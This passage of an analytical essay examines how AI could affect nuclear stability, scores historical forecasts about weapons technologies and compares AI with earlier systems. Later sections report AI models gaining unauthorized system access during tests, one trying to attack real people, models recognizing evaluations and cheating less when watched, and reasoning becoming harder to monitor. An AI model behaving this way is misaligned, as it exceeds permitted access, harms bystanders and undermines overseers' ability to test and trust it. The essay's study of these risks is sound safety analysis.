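A war between the United States and China would be a harder test. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) warn about "entanglement", in which nuclear and conventional forces share equipment or become hard to tell apart. Non-nuclear weapons threaten some of the radars and satellites that provide nuclear warning and communications, so a strike meant to win a conventional battle could look like preparation for a nuclear attack. AI that found more of these targets, and found them faster, would increase that risk.

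A commentary in War on the Rocks proposes that the United States stop targeting Chinese and Russian nuclear forces, because enough of them would survive anyway and threatening them could cause panic in a conventional war. This political remedy would help little if technology is the main problem, since crews can retarget missiles quickly and the tracking software would remain. It could help a great deal if intentions matter more, but only if Beijing and Moscow believed the United States had stopped.

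Technology probably matters most for weaker states. South Asian Voices applies Talmadge's argument to India and Pakistan and finds it mostly fits. In 2019, India launched airstrikes inside Pakistan even though its air force still lacked the Rafale fighters it wanted, which suggests that resolve mattered more than equipment.

The review draws the same lesson from 1999, when Pakistan attacked the Kargil sector of Kashmir using a plan it had made before its 1998 nuclear tests. This case is more ambiguous because Pakistan carried out the plan only after the tests, so its leaders may have been relying on nuclear weapons to limit India's response. If so, nuclear weapons were necessary for the attack but not sufficient.

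The reviewer accepts that Cold War lessons may not fully apply in South Asia, where the rivals share a border and the weaker one has more reason to fear a first strike. Small arsenals make this fear more reasonable. A tracking program that would almost certainly miss some launchers in a force of 50 might well find every launcher in a force of 10. The same AI could leave Russia's arsenal fairly secure and North Korea's badly exposed, regardless of what any government intended.

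### Observations that would tell them apart

American AI that could find Russian missile submarines might well find British ones too, yet nobody expects Britain to prepare for an American first strike. A new capability frightens only governments that already distrust its owner. People who emphasize technology can accept this, since they are writing about rivals. The disagreement is therefore over how much weapons affect stability once a rivalry exists.

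The best evidence would come from a change in either technology or politics while the other stayed the same. If the United States demonstrated a much better way to track mobile missiles during a politically calm year, and China or Russia soon shortened its launch procedures, technology would look like the main cause. The political explanation would be stronger if they shortened those procedures only during a confrontation and relaxed them afterward, even though American tracking kept improving.

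Records from inside a crisis could be more decisive. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) classifies crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and by how well the participants can control escalation. The strongest evidence that technology drives instability would be a crisis in which leaders on both sides wanted to hold back, but one side prepared to fire because it expected to lose its missiles within hours. Talmadge's view would be stronger if records showed that a government had deliberately tied AI to its nuclear threats, knowing the risk and hoping that the other side would give way first.

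## How accurate were the forecasts overall?

Forecasters were somewhat better at predicting how governments would respond to a new technology than how well it would work, though the sample is too small to prove much. Their warnings of trouble came true more often than their predictions of stability. Their claims about the risk of nuclear war are almost impossible to assess, because no such war has happened and nearly all of the claims are consistent with that.

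### A scoring rule

Old forecasts often combine several claims. A critic of MIRVs might have predicted that they would work, that both governments would deploy thousands of warheads, and that each would then be more willing to strike first. The table separates technical claims (whether a technology will work, and how well), behavioral claims (what governments will do about it) and claims about the risk of war.

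A claim counts as borne out if it came true roughly when predicted, or within about 20 years if the forecaster gave no date. It is wrong if events clearly contradicted it. It is mixed if only part of it came true, if it held for only some of the period, or if something else may explain the result. It is untestable if the conditions for a test never arose, or if peace would be consistent with the claim being either true or false.

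The table omits forecasts that are too vague to score, such as the 2015 claim that submarines were becoming much easier to detect. Seven of the MIRV entries come from the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearings in 1969.

| Technology | Forecaster and date | Claim | Kind | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Bush, 1945 | No accurate intercontinental rocket for a very long time | Technical | Soviet ICBM flew in 1957 | Wrong |
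| Guidance | Gamow, late 1940s | Inertial instruments cannot tell which way is down | Technical | They guided a bomber across the United States in 1953 | Wrong |
| Guidance | Press, 2006 | China will react strongly to American superiority, Russia mildly | Behavioral | China is expanding fast, for unclear reasons; Russia built new weapons | Mixed |
| Guidance | Schlesinger's critics, 1974 | Limited strike options make nuclear use likelier | War risk | No nuclear use | Untestable |
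| MIRVs | US arms control agency, 1969 | Large Soviet missiles could carry eight warheads each by 1978 | Technical | They did from 1974 | Borne out |
| MIRVs | Critics, 1969 | Silo missiles will become nearly obsolete for retaliation | Technical | More vulnerable, but still in service | Mixed |
| MIRVs | Critics, 1969 | Warhead numbers will multiply | Behavioral | Soviet ICBM warheads rose fivefold in 20 years | Borne out |
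| MIRVs | Critics, 1969 | Governments will feel pressure to fire on warning | Behavioral | Moscow built the means, but had started earlier | Mixed |
| MIRVs | Critics, 1969 | Arms control will be virtually impossible | Behavioral | Largely true until 1987 | Mixed |
| MIRVs | House subcommittee, 1969 | Limits on silo size or payload may turn the race in new directions | Behavioral | SALT I capped launchers; warheads and accuracy grew | Borne out |
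| MIRVs | Critics, 1969 | A first strike will be more tempting in a crisis | War risk | No first strike | Untestable |
| MIRVs | Foster, 1969 | American MIRVs will be stabilizing | War risk | No first strike | Untestable |
| MIRVs | Common US estimate, late 1970s | Soviet missiles will soon be able to destroy 90% of American ICBMs | Technical | They barely could by 1991 | Wrong |
| SSBNs | Wohlstetter, 1958 | Polaris will have severe trouble receiving orders | Technical | Reviewers found dangerous gaps in 1968 | Borne out |
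| SSBNs | Burke, 1961 | Polaris cannot be detected | Technical | American hydrophones tracked it; no known lasting Soviet success | Mixed |
| SSBNs | Burke, 1958 | Missile submarines will discourage an arms race | Behavioral | Washington also built 1,000 Minuteman missiles | Wrong |
| SSBNs | Posen, 1982 | A conventional naval war would threaten Soviet SSBNs | Behavioral | US Navy announced such a plan in 1986 | Borne out |
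| SSBNs | Posen, 1982 | That could lead to nuclear escalation | War risk | No such war | Untestable |
| Satellites | Khrushchev, 1955 | Inspection from above will serve espionage | Behavioral | Photographs gave planners their targets | Borne out |
| Satellites | Eisenhower, 1955 | Inspection from above will relax tensions | Behavioral | Alarmed Moscow in 1961, aided agreement in 1972 | Mixed |
| Satellites | Eisenhower, 1955 | It will reduce the danger of surprise attack | War risk | No surprise attack | Untestable |
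| Computers | Brown, 1979 | The simulated-attack error cannot recur | Technical | Another simulation caused an alert four months later, elsewhere | Mixed |
| Computers | Parnas, 1985 | Nobody can make missile defense software trustworthy | Technical | Nobody built the system | Untestable |
| Computers | Computer scientists, 1980s | A computer error could start a nuclear war | War risk | No such war | Untestable |

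### Which claims did best

Of the nine behavioral claims, four proved right, four were mixed and one was wrong. Of the nine technical claims, two proved right, three were mixed, three were wrong and one was untestable. If a mixed verdict counts as half a success, the behavioral claims score six out of nine and the testable technical claims score three and a half out of eight. Changing two of the behavioral verdicts from right to wrong would erase the difference, and four of the nine behavioral claims come from a single set of hearings.

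Some of the behavioral claims were also easy to get right, such as the claim that people planning attacks on missile bases would want photographs of them. The technical claims were often about how far engineering could go, which people tend to underestimate. Bush and Gamow both did, as did the AI researchers in the 2017 survey that Horowitz cites.

Estimates of an enemy's forces were usually too high, as American forecasts were for Soviet ICBM launchers in 1960 and for ICBM warheads in the early 1980s. These forecasters correctly predicted growth but greatly overestimated it, so judging them only on whether forces grew would make them seem more accurate than they were.

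Reassuring forecasts were less accurate than warnings. Four of the testable claims were reassuring: both of Burke's, Eisenhower's hope for calmer relations, and Brown's assurance to President Carter. One was wrong and three were mixed. Of the ten testable warnings, six were right, three were mixed and one was wrong. The claims by Bush, Gamow and Press fit neither group. Most of the accurate warnings concerned weapons and peacetime competition, so they provide evidence about arms-race stability but little about crises.

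Grauer reviewed the journal issue that contained Talmadge's Cold War cases and concluded that dire predictions about emerging technologies causing arms races, hasty wars and inadvertent escalation are not justified. This record gives some reason to question that conclusion, because the arms-race predictions about MIRVs were largely correct. The predictions about hasty wars and inadvertent escalation remain unresolved.

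The counts cover well-known forecasts, not a random sample, so they cannot give a general success rate. Historians remember Bush because he was so wrong, and the MIRV critics partly because Kissinger later expressed regret. A forgotten memo that correctly predicted no great change has little chance of appearing in such a table.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

If the yearly chance of nuclear war is a constant *p*, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − p)⁸¹, which is 5% when *p* is about 3.6%. By the usual 95% standard, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is hard to reconcile with a risk above 3.6% a year, but it is consistent with any lower figure.

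The real risk has surely not been constant. If it had been concentrated in three crises, each with a 25% chance of war, and zero the rest of the time, the chance of peace would still have been 42%. A century of peace is therefore consistent with a few weeks of extreme danger.

The effect of a single technology is even harder to detect. If a new weapon doubled the yearly risk of war from 1% to 2% for 20 years, the chance of peace over those years would fall only from 82% to 67%. It would take almost 300 years of peace for the evidence to favor a 1% yearly risk over a 2% risk by 20 to 1.

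A forecast can fail to come true without being wrong. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists several earlier expert surveys, including one from 2005 in which the median estimate among 79 specialists in proliferation and national security was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but an event with a 20% chance of happening should fail to happen about four times out of five.

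Forecasters can also disagree enormously without the outcome proving any of them wrong. The Carnegie Endowment describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. The highest estimate was 0.02%, about four million times the lowest. No explosion occurred that month, as all eight had expected.

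### How well experts predict over 25 years

A better test would collect precise forecasts in advance and score all of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has done this with political experts for decades. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) evaluates forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons. The 1997 forecasters also predicted which borders would change. Each forecast covered the next 5, 10 or 25 years.

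Forecast accuracy was measured with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

Specialists forecast proliferation more accurately than other educated forecasters, averaging 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). When specialists gave a country a better than even chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others, so they were not just quicker to raise the alarm. Expertise did not help on borders, where specialists averaged 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092. Both groups did worse as the forecasts reached further ahead, and their errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on proliferation.

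The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. Still, the proliferation result fits the behavioral claims in the table. People who study nuclear programs may have a useful sense of what governments will build.

The results on war are far less secure. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no war occurred. If one had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others on the combined 10- and 25-year forecasts, at 0.85 against 0.73.

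Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes. If an event happens, the penalty is −ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave it. The penalty is 4.6 for a 1% forecast and 2.3 for a 10% forecast. Under the Brier score, the penalties are 0.98 and 0.81, which are much closer together. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a much stronger reason not to dismiss a small risk but, like the Brier score, it penalizes them for doing so only if a war occurs.

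### Near misses as partial evidence

Since there are no wars to count, one alternative is to count near misses, but people disagree about what qualifies. Williams and colleagues compare six lists, whose rates run from one near miss every two years to one every 24. The longer lists include many false alarms and accidents. The shortest, by the French analyst Bruno Tertrais, has only three cases between 1945 and 2017, all occasions when someone very seriously considered using nuclear weapons.

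Near misses can be read as evidence that safeguards work, since people or machines stopped every one, or as evidence that we were lucky each time. The number of cases alone doesn't show which reading is right. Twenty near misses without a war would be consistent, at the 95% level, with any chance of war per near miss up to about 14%. With Tertrais's three cases, the upper limit is about 63%.

How each case ended is more informative. If three independent checks each catch a false alarm 90% of the time, the chance that it gets past all three is one in a thousand. With only one check, or with three that depend on the same faulty data, the chance is one in ten. The false alarm of June 1980, caused by a faulty chip, fits the case of independent checks, because officers had several separate signs that the warning was false. The Soviet alarm of 1983 is more worrying because so much seems to have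 depended on Petrov's judgment, though the radars also gave him grounds for doubt.

New documents can change how dangerous a near miss appears. Miles's archival work made the 1983 Able Archer scare look less dangerous. Then in 2021 the US government released intelligence suggesting that, during the exercise, a Soviet air force commander in Eastern Europe had ordered units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. This does not show that leaders in Moscow meant to attack, but it makes a mistake lower in the chain of command more plausible.

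The 1997 forecasters who thought deterrence was fragile also saw many more moments when the Cold War could have become a nuclear war, with a correlation of 0.79. They may have formed that opinion from the cases or judged the cases by it, so an expert's list of near misses is not independent support for that expert's view of the risk.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A warning can seem wrong in hindsight because people acted on it. If Washington and Moscow had banned MIRVs in 1970, the number of Soviet ICBM warheads might have stayed far lower, and the people who criticized MIRVs in 1969 would now seem alarmist. By contrast, Wohlstetter's warning about Polaris seems accurate partly because the Navy was slow to fix its communications.

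Brier scores, where lower is better, can be unfair to analysts who correctly warn of a risk that is then reduced. Suppose an analyst correctly says that a failure is 40% likely if nobody acts. The government acts, the risk falls to 10%, and the failure does not happen. The analyst scores 0.16, while a colleague who said 10% from the start, without knowing that anything needed fixing, scores 0.01.

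Other forecasts help bring about what they predict. MacKenzie argued that predictions of greater missile accuracy attracted the money that produced it. American fears of a "window of vulnerability" were mistaken, but they came partly true for the Soviet Union once the United States had built the MX missile.

The remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a failure if governments adopt a safeguard and the chance if they do not. Researchers can then check only the forecast whose condition came true. Williams and colleagues also point out that someone who expects less risk after an arms control agreement may not think the agreement reduces it. They may see the agreement as a sign that relations have improved.

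### Forecasts of AI's effect on nuclear risk

The most detailed numbers come from Williams and colleagues' survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting work. Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within some five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The experts disagreed widely, with half giving answers between 1% and 18.5%. Few participants came from Russia or East Asia.

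Respondents also estimated how a policy of assessing AI's risks would change the risk of catastrophe. The median expert expected a 20% reduction, and the median superforecaster expected 7%. Taken literally, the experts' answer implies that at least a fifth of the risk involves AI in some way, since a policy aimed at AI could not otherwise remove that much. But both groups expected a larger reduction from a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, with medians of 25% for experts and 15% for superforecasters.

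Another answer is relevant to the fear that AI will expose hidden forces. The median participant would not change their forecast of catastrophe if missile submarines became more detectable by 2030. Many individuals would change theirs, but some would raise it and others would lower it. This result fits poorly with the counterforce argument, but it measures opinion, and the question did not specify how much more detectable the submarines would be.

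The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a wider range of dangers. In its survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The causes participants most often expected were cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

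The same survey asked about an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. A forecast of AI's effect needs conditional estimates like these, but the published summary does not give a separate figure for nuclear war.

Secrecy makes even technical forecasts about nuclear AI hard to score. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked experienced forecasters whether neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, would become an essential part of American or Chinese nuclear command systems by January 2028. The answer would count as yes only if credible public reports confirmed it by January 2038. The median forecasts were 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

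Those figures combine the chance of adoption with the chance that the public finds out. One forecaster gave China a 70% chance of adopting the technology and the United States 60%, but put the chance of the public learning about it at 15% for China and 35% for the United States. Multiplying gives the chance of publicly known adoption as about 11% for China and 21% for the United States, which reverses the order. If no report appears by 2038, it will be unclear whether the countries didn't adopt the technology or adopted it in secret.

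The head of Strategic Command has said that AI helps to interpret the command's data. That probably does not settle the question, because Wehsener and colleagues specified functions such as selecting targets and planning a missile's path.

Williams and colleagues also asked whether all eight states that openly possess nuclear weapons would declare by January 1, 2030 that humans will stay in control of launching them. That forecast will be easier to check because anyone can score it from published statements, though a government could make the declaration without changing its software.

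## How does AI differ from the earlier technologies?

AI differs from the earlier technologies most in being harder to test and changing faster. It also has more uses, and rivals cannot easily see or count it, but some older technologies shared those traits. Because of these differences, only some of the history applies to AI.

### What makes an analogy good

In a good analogy, the same cause would produce the same effect in both cases. Officers recognized that the June 1980 alarm was false because they could check data that the faulty chip had not affected. The case is a useful precedent for AI if people use it to ask whether officers would still have separate data, and not just to show that a machine nearly caused a disaster.

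*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Critics often reject the comparison because AI is software with many civilian uses, private companies develop it, it changes quickly, and governments disagree about its risks. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies are quite different. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

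This defense works better for choosing policies than for making forecasts. Negotiators can learn from the Baruch Plan even if AI is nothing like uranium. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a rival could object to an AI agreement for the same reason. But a prediction that AI will tempt states to strike first, as accurate missiles supposedly did, also requires the technical cause of that temptation to apply to AI.

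In *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the think tank CSIS, Philipp Rombach examines four examples that recur in writing about AI and nuclear command: the film *WarGames*, the Soviet Perimeter system, Petrov's false alarm in 1983 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. He argues that writers tend to treat such examples as proof when they are only illustrations. Several scholars, for instance, describe Perimeter as fully automatic, although officers had to make the final decision. Such errors spread easily, and Rombach himself blames a training tape for the 1979 false alarm, a version that the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

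Even fiction can be a good guide if it depicts the mechanism accurately. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into a NORAD computer and almost starts a nuclear war. President Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this was plausible, and Vessey replied a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. A classified directive on computer security followed in 1984. The film was useful to Reagan because it showed the telephone modems and vulnerable computers of its time, but it misleadingly showed a computer taking control of the missiles, which NORAD's computers had no authority to launch.

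Rombach is less convincing about Petrov. He argues that AI combining data from several sensors might also have dismissed the alarm, and that 42-year-old Soviet equipment is a poor basis for a case against AI. He may be right about the sensors, but Petrov also knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and a faster processor would not have supplied that information.

### One technology with many uses

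A missile submarine has one main use, whereas AI could help with almost every task in nuclear command. Andrew Fishberg, another contributor to the CSIS collection, compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. He divides nuclear command into monitoring, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them, and expects AI to help with many parts of this work.

Digital computers were general-purpose too. By the 1960s they processed radar data, steered Minuteman missiles and helped planners assign weapons to targets. Their effect on nuclear risk depended on how they were used. They made silos easier to destroy when used in missiles and produced false alarms when used in warning centers. AI's effects also need to be assessed use by use, because a program that searches satellite images for launchers has little in common with a language model that advises a president.

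AI's breadth creates a new danger when several of these jobs depend on the same model. If a government builds its warning, intelligence and advisory tools on one commercial model, a single flaw could cause errors in all three, just as a shared fault can cause errors in two sensors. Buying from different suppliers would reduce this risk, though models trained on much the same data may still share some faults.

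### Copies and updates

Stealing an AI model is closer to stealing a missile than to stealing the plans for one. A country that stole missile plans still had to build the missile, which could take years, while a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model as soon as they have the computers. But the thief would still lack most of a nuclear command system, including satellites, secure communications and trained officers.

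Developers can change software after deployment. They can correct a fault in every copy within a day, or introduce one just as quickly. Older systems allowed this to a lesser degree. For example, NORAD rewrote some of its software after the 1980 alarms. A nuclear command can refuse updates until it has tested them, but it would then be using an older model, and an enemy would have longer to study that model's weaknesses.

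### Private developers

Private companies built much of the earlier technology, including Lockheed's Polaris missile and IBM's SAGE computers, but the government was the main customer, set the requirements and controlled the test results. AI companies develop their models mostly for civilians, so armed forces have less influence over the design, and rivals may be able to buy similar products.

The companies also hold much of the evidence about how their models fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in relevant records that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A defense ministry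 that used a commercial model might depend on the developer to search this thoroughly. For nuclear work, the ministry could instead insist on a contract that gives it the records and lets it run the model on its own computers.

### What rivals can see

Algorithms emit no radiation, and Fishberg points out that data centers are not distinctively military and are hard to monitor. Missiles were also partly hidden, since satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile. But rivals were mostly unsure of the missiles' quality, whereas they may not know whether a military AI system exists at all.

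Several of the works that Hatz reviewed propose monitoring computer chips instead. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. One of these works, a 2023 study of nuclear verification by Mauricio Baker, concluded that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than checks inspectors have already managed, if governments focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. Other works in the review point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that a trained model can spread once its developer releases it.

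Chip monitoring suits agreements about the largest models, which need enormous numbers of chips to train. It would do less to limit some of the nuclear uses that worry analysts most. A program that recognizes missile launchers, for example, can be small enough to run on a drone.

### How engineers certified missiles and warheads

Flight tests measured how far a missile landed from its target, but tests of a complete weapon were rare. The United States has never exploded a live nuclear warhead carried by an ICBM, and has exploded only one carried by a submarine-launched missile, a Polaris, in May 1962. Engineers later found that a safety device in that type of warhead could jam. By one estimate, up to three-quarters of the warheads of one version might have failed to explode in the mid-1960s. The Air Force tried four times that decade to launch a Minuteman from an operational silo and succeeded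 once.

Testing alone can support only modest claims about reliability. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need about 3/*p* tests without a single failure:

| Claim | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| A missile works at least 80% of the time | 14 launches |
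| A warning system raises a false alarm on no more than one day in 10,000 | 30,000 days, or 82 years |
| A warhead has no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding by accident | 3 billion trials |

Since 1968, American rules have required that a warhead's chance of an accidental nuclear explosion under normal conditions be below one in a billion over its lifetime. Testing this directly would take about three billion trials, which nobody could run, so engineers rely on the design. If an accidental explosion requires three independent barriers to fail, each with a failure rate below one in a thousand, engineers can test each barrier about 3,000 times and multiply the failure rates. The argument works only if no single cause, such as a fire, can defeat all three.

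The United States has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1992. Its laboratories now take sample warheads apart and combine what they find with computer models and data from more than 1,000 past explosions. For each important part, they estimate the margin by which it should exceed the minimum requirement and check that this margin is larger than the uncertainty in the estimate. Making these estimates requires a good understanding of the physics.

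A team independent of the developer checks missile software for any way it could cause an unauthorized launch. Warning software had a weaker record, since the moon and later fragments of satellites set off alarms in radars that were already in service.

### Why these methods fit AI less well

Most of what an AI model has learned is in its weights, which reviewers cannot read as they would read code. They can read the reasoning that some models write out before answering, but models can increasingly solve problems without it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six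 minutes for the previous best. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind those results, concluded that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than expected.

AI is much cheaper to test than a missile. Engineers could run a warning program on decades of recorded satellite data within days, which would provide much of the 82 years of experience in the table. But the records contain no nuclear attack. They also cover only the conditions in which the sensors have operated so far, and an enemy can choose different ones.

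Suppose a program recognizes 99% of launchers in familiar surroundings and 40% under a new type of camouflage. If 5% of the test images show the new camouflage, the program scores about 96% on the test. If the enemy then uses that camouflage on every launcher, the program finds only 40% of them.

Fishberg argues that nuclear command needs guarantees about worst-case performance, not just good average performance. He reports that researchers can now prove such guarantees for certain classes of AI problems. A proof might show, for example, that no small change to an image can alter how a program classifies it. That would rule out one kind of deception, but it would not show that the program could recognize an attack unlike any in its training data.

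### Models that recognize tests

Unlike missiles, which performed the same way whether or not anyone was measuring them, current AI models often recognize a test, and some behave differently when they do. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, 凤凰网科技 reported. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but revealed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

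The evidence on how much this changes their behavior is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, which suggests that such tests can make a model look less safe than it is. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its success rate in opposite directions.

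Newer models may be more sensitive to being told that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the blogger peralice (2026), describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% when one added sentence said the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic published little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer.

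A model can also mistake reality for a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a separate incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

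A similar mistake could be disastrous in a nuclear crisis. Language models learn about nuclear war almost entirely from history, fiction, exercises and academic studies, because no two countries have ever exchanged nuclear strikes. A model might therefore treat a real crisis as another exercise and recommend a bolder move than it otherwise would.

People recognize tests too. In 2014 the US Air Force implicated about 90 missile launch officers at one base in cheating on their proficiency exams. Armed forces use surprise inspections partly for this reason, and they could hide AI tests among routine work. Test recognition is mainly a problem for language models used in planning and advice. A program that only classifies heat sources has no obvious way to reason about why it was given an image, though it may still do worse on real data if the simulated data differ in a way nobody noticed.

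AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) acknowledges that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. This is a reason to use the same method in nuclear command that engineers used with warheads, surrounding an unreliable part with barriers that can be tested separately.

### How fast the technologies arrived

The earlier technologies took four to fourteen years to get from an early proposal to first use. The starting dates are partly a matter of judgment, because most of these ideas had precursors.

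| Technology | Early American proposal or study | First in service | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance for ICBMs | 1946 | 1959 | 13 |
| MIRVs | 1962 | 1970 | 8 |
| Missile submarines | 1956 | 1960 | 4 |
| Reconnaissance satellites | 1946 | 1960 | 14 |
| Warning computers | 1950 | 1958 | 8 |

AI differs from these earlier technologies more in how fast it improves once people start using it than in how fast it is first developed. Some of the earlier programs moved quickly at first. Corona, for example, returned its first film about two and a half years after President Eisenhower approved it. But missile accuracy took three decades to improve about thirtyfold.

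AI progress also seems to be speeding up. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The estimate covers only one company, and well-specified tasks are very different from judging an ambiguous warning.

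Rivals may also catch up sooner in AI. The United States deployed MIRVs about four years before the Soviet Union did. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly matching American models at it within a few months. This is only one ability, and an unwelcome one, but it suggests a lead in AI could be too short to base a nuclear strategy on.

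Nuclear forces change much more slowly than AI. An American network for sending orders to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, and the missile that Sentinel will replace entered service in 1970. If a command needs five years to buy and certify an AI system, and developers release a better model every six months, the system will be ten generations old when it enters service.

This delay for testing gives engineers time to find faults, so AI can advance quickly in the laboratory without being rushed into nuclear forces. But the delay also tempts governments to shorten the testing, especially if they fear a rival has something better. Intelligence and planning staffs can adopt new software sooner than a warning center, so faults may first affect nuclear decisions through the reports those staffs write.

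The mismatch is worst for states whose defenses take years to build. After learning what a rival's software can recognize, a missile crew can change its routes within days, but a navy may need more than a decade to design and build quieter submarines.

### Effects in combination

Trinkunas and Lin worry about AI mainly in combination with widespread sensors and with fast, precise conventional weapons. Studying one technology at a time can miss the effect of such a combination. Destroying a mobile launcher, for example, takes five steps, from observing it to hitting it before it has moved too far. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of all five:

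| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% at every step | 3% |
| 80% at one step, 50% at the others | 5% |
| 80% at every step | 33% |
| 80% at four steps, 10% at the other | 4% |

Improving all five steps of a strike on launchers makes the attacker about ten times as likely to succeed, while improving only one barely helps. Researchers who study each step separately could easily overlook this combined effect. But one weak step cancels most of the gain, so a defender who can reliably hide launchers under cover does not also need to jam the communications or outrun the weapon.

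Earlier technologies also took effect in combination. Silos became vulnerable only because satellites had located them, guidance had become accurate and MIRVs had supplied enough warheads. AI too has to be considered alongside other technologies, which is a reason to use several precedents together. Each can inform an estimate for one step, and the estimates then have to be combined.

Assault Breaker, an American program that began in 1978, is a precedent for combining sensors, computers and guided weapons. Airborne radar would find Soviet tank columns far behind the front, and computers would direct missiles carrying small guided weapons toward them. Such systems alarmed Moscow before any were in service. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, warned that they were approaching nuclear weapons in effectiveness. A radar aircraft and a missile that grew out of the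 program were used in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition could follow Iraqi columns across open desert but struggled to find mobile Scuds, whose crews hid them.

Each side's systems can also react to the other's. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Paul Bracken argued that the superpowers' warning systems and forces had become so closely linked that an alert on one side could set off an alert on the other, which might cause the first side to raise its alert level further. People had to approve each step, and moving forces took time. If AI on both sides monitored changes in readiness and immediately recommended a response, the same cycle could run much faster, unless commanders agreed in advance to wait before acting on the recommendations.
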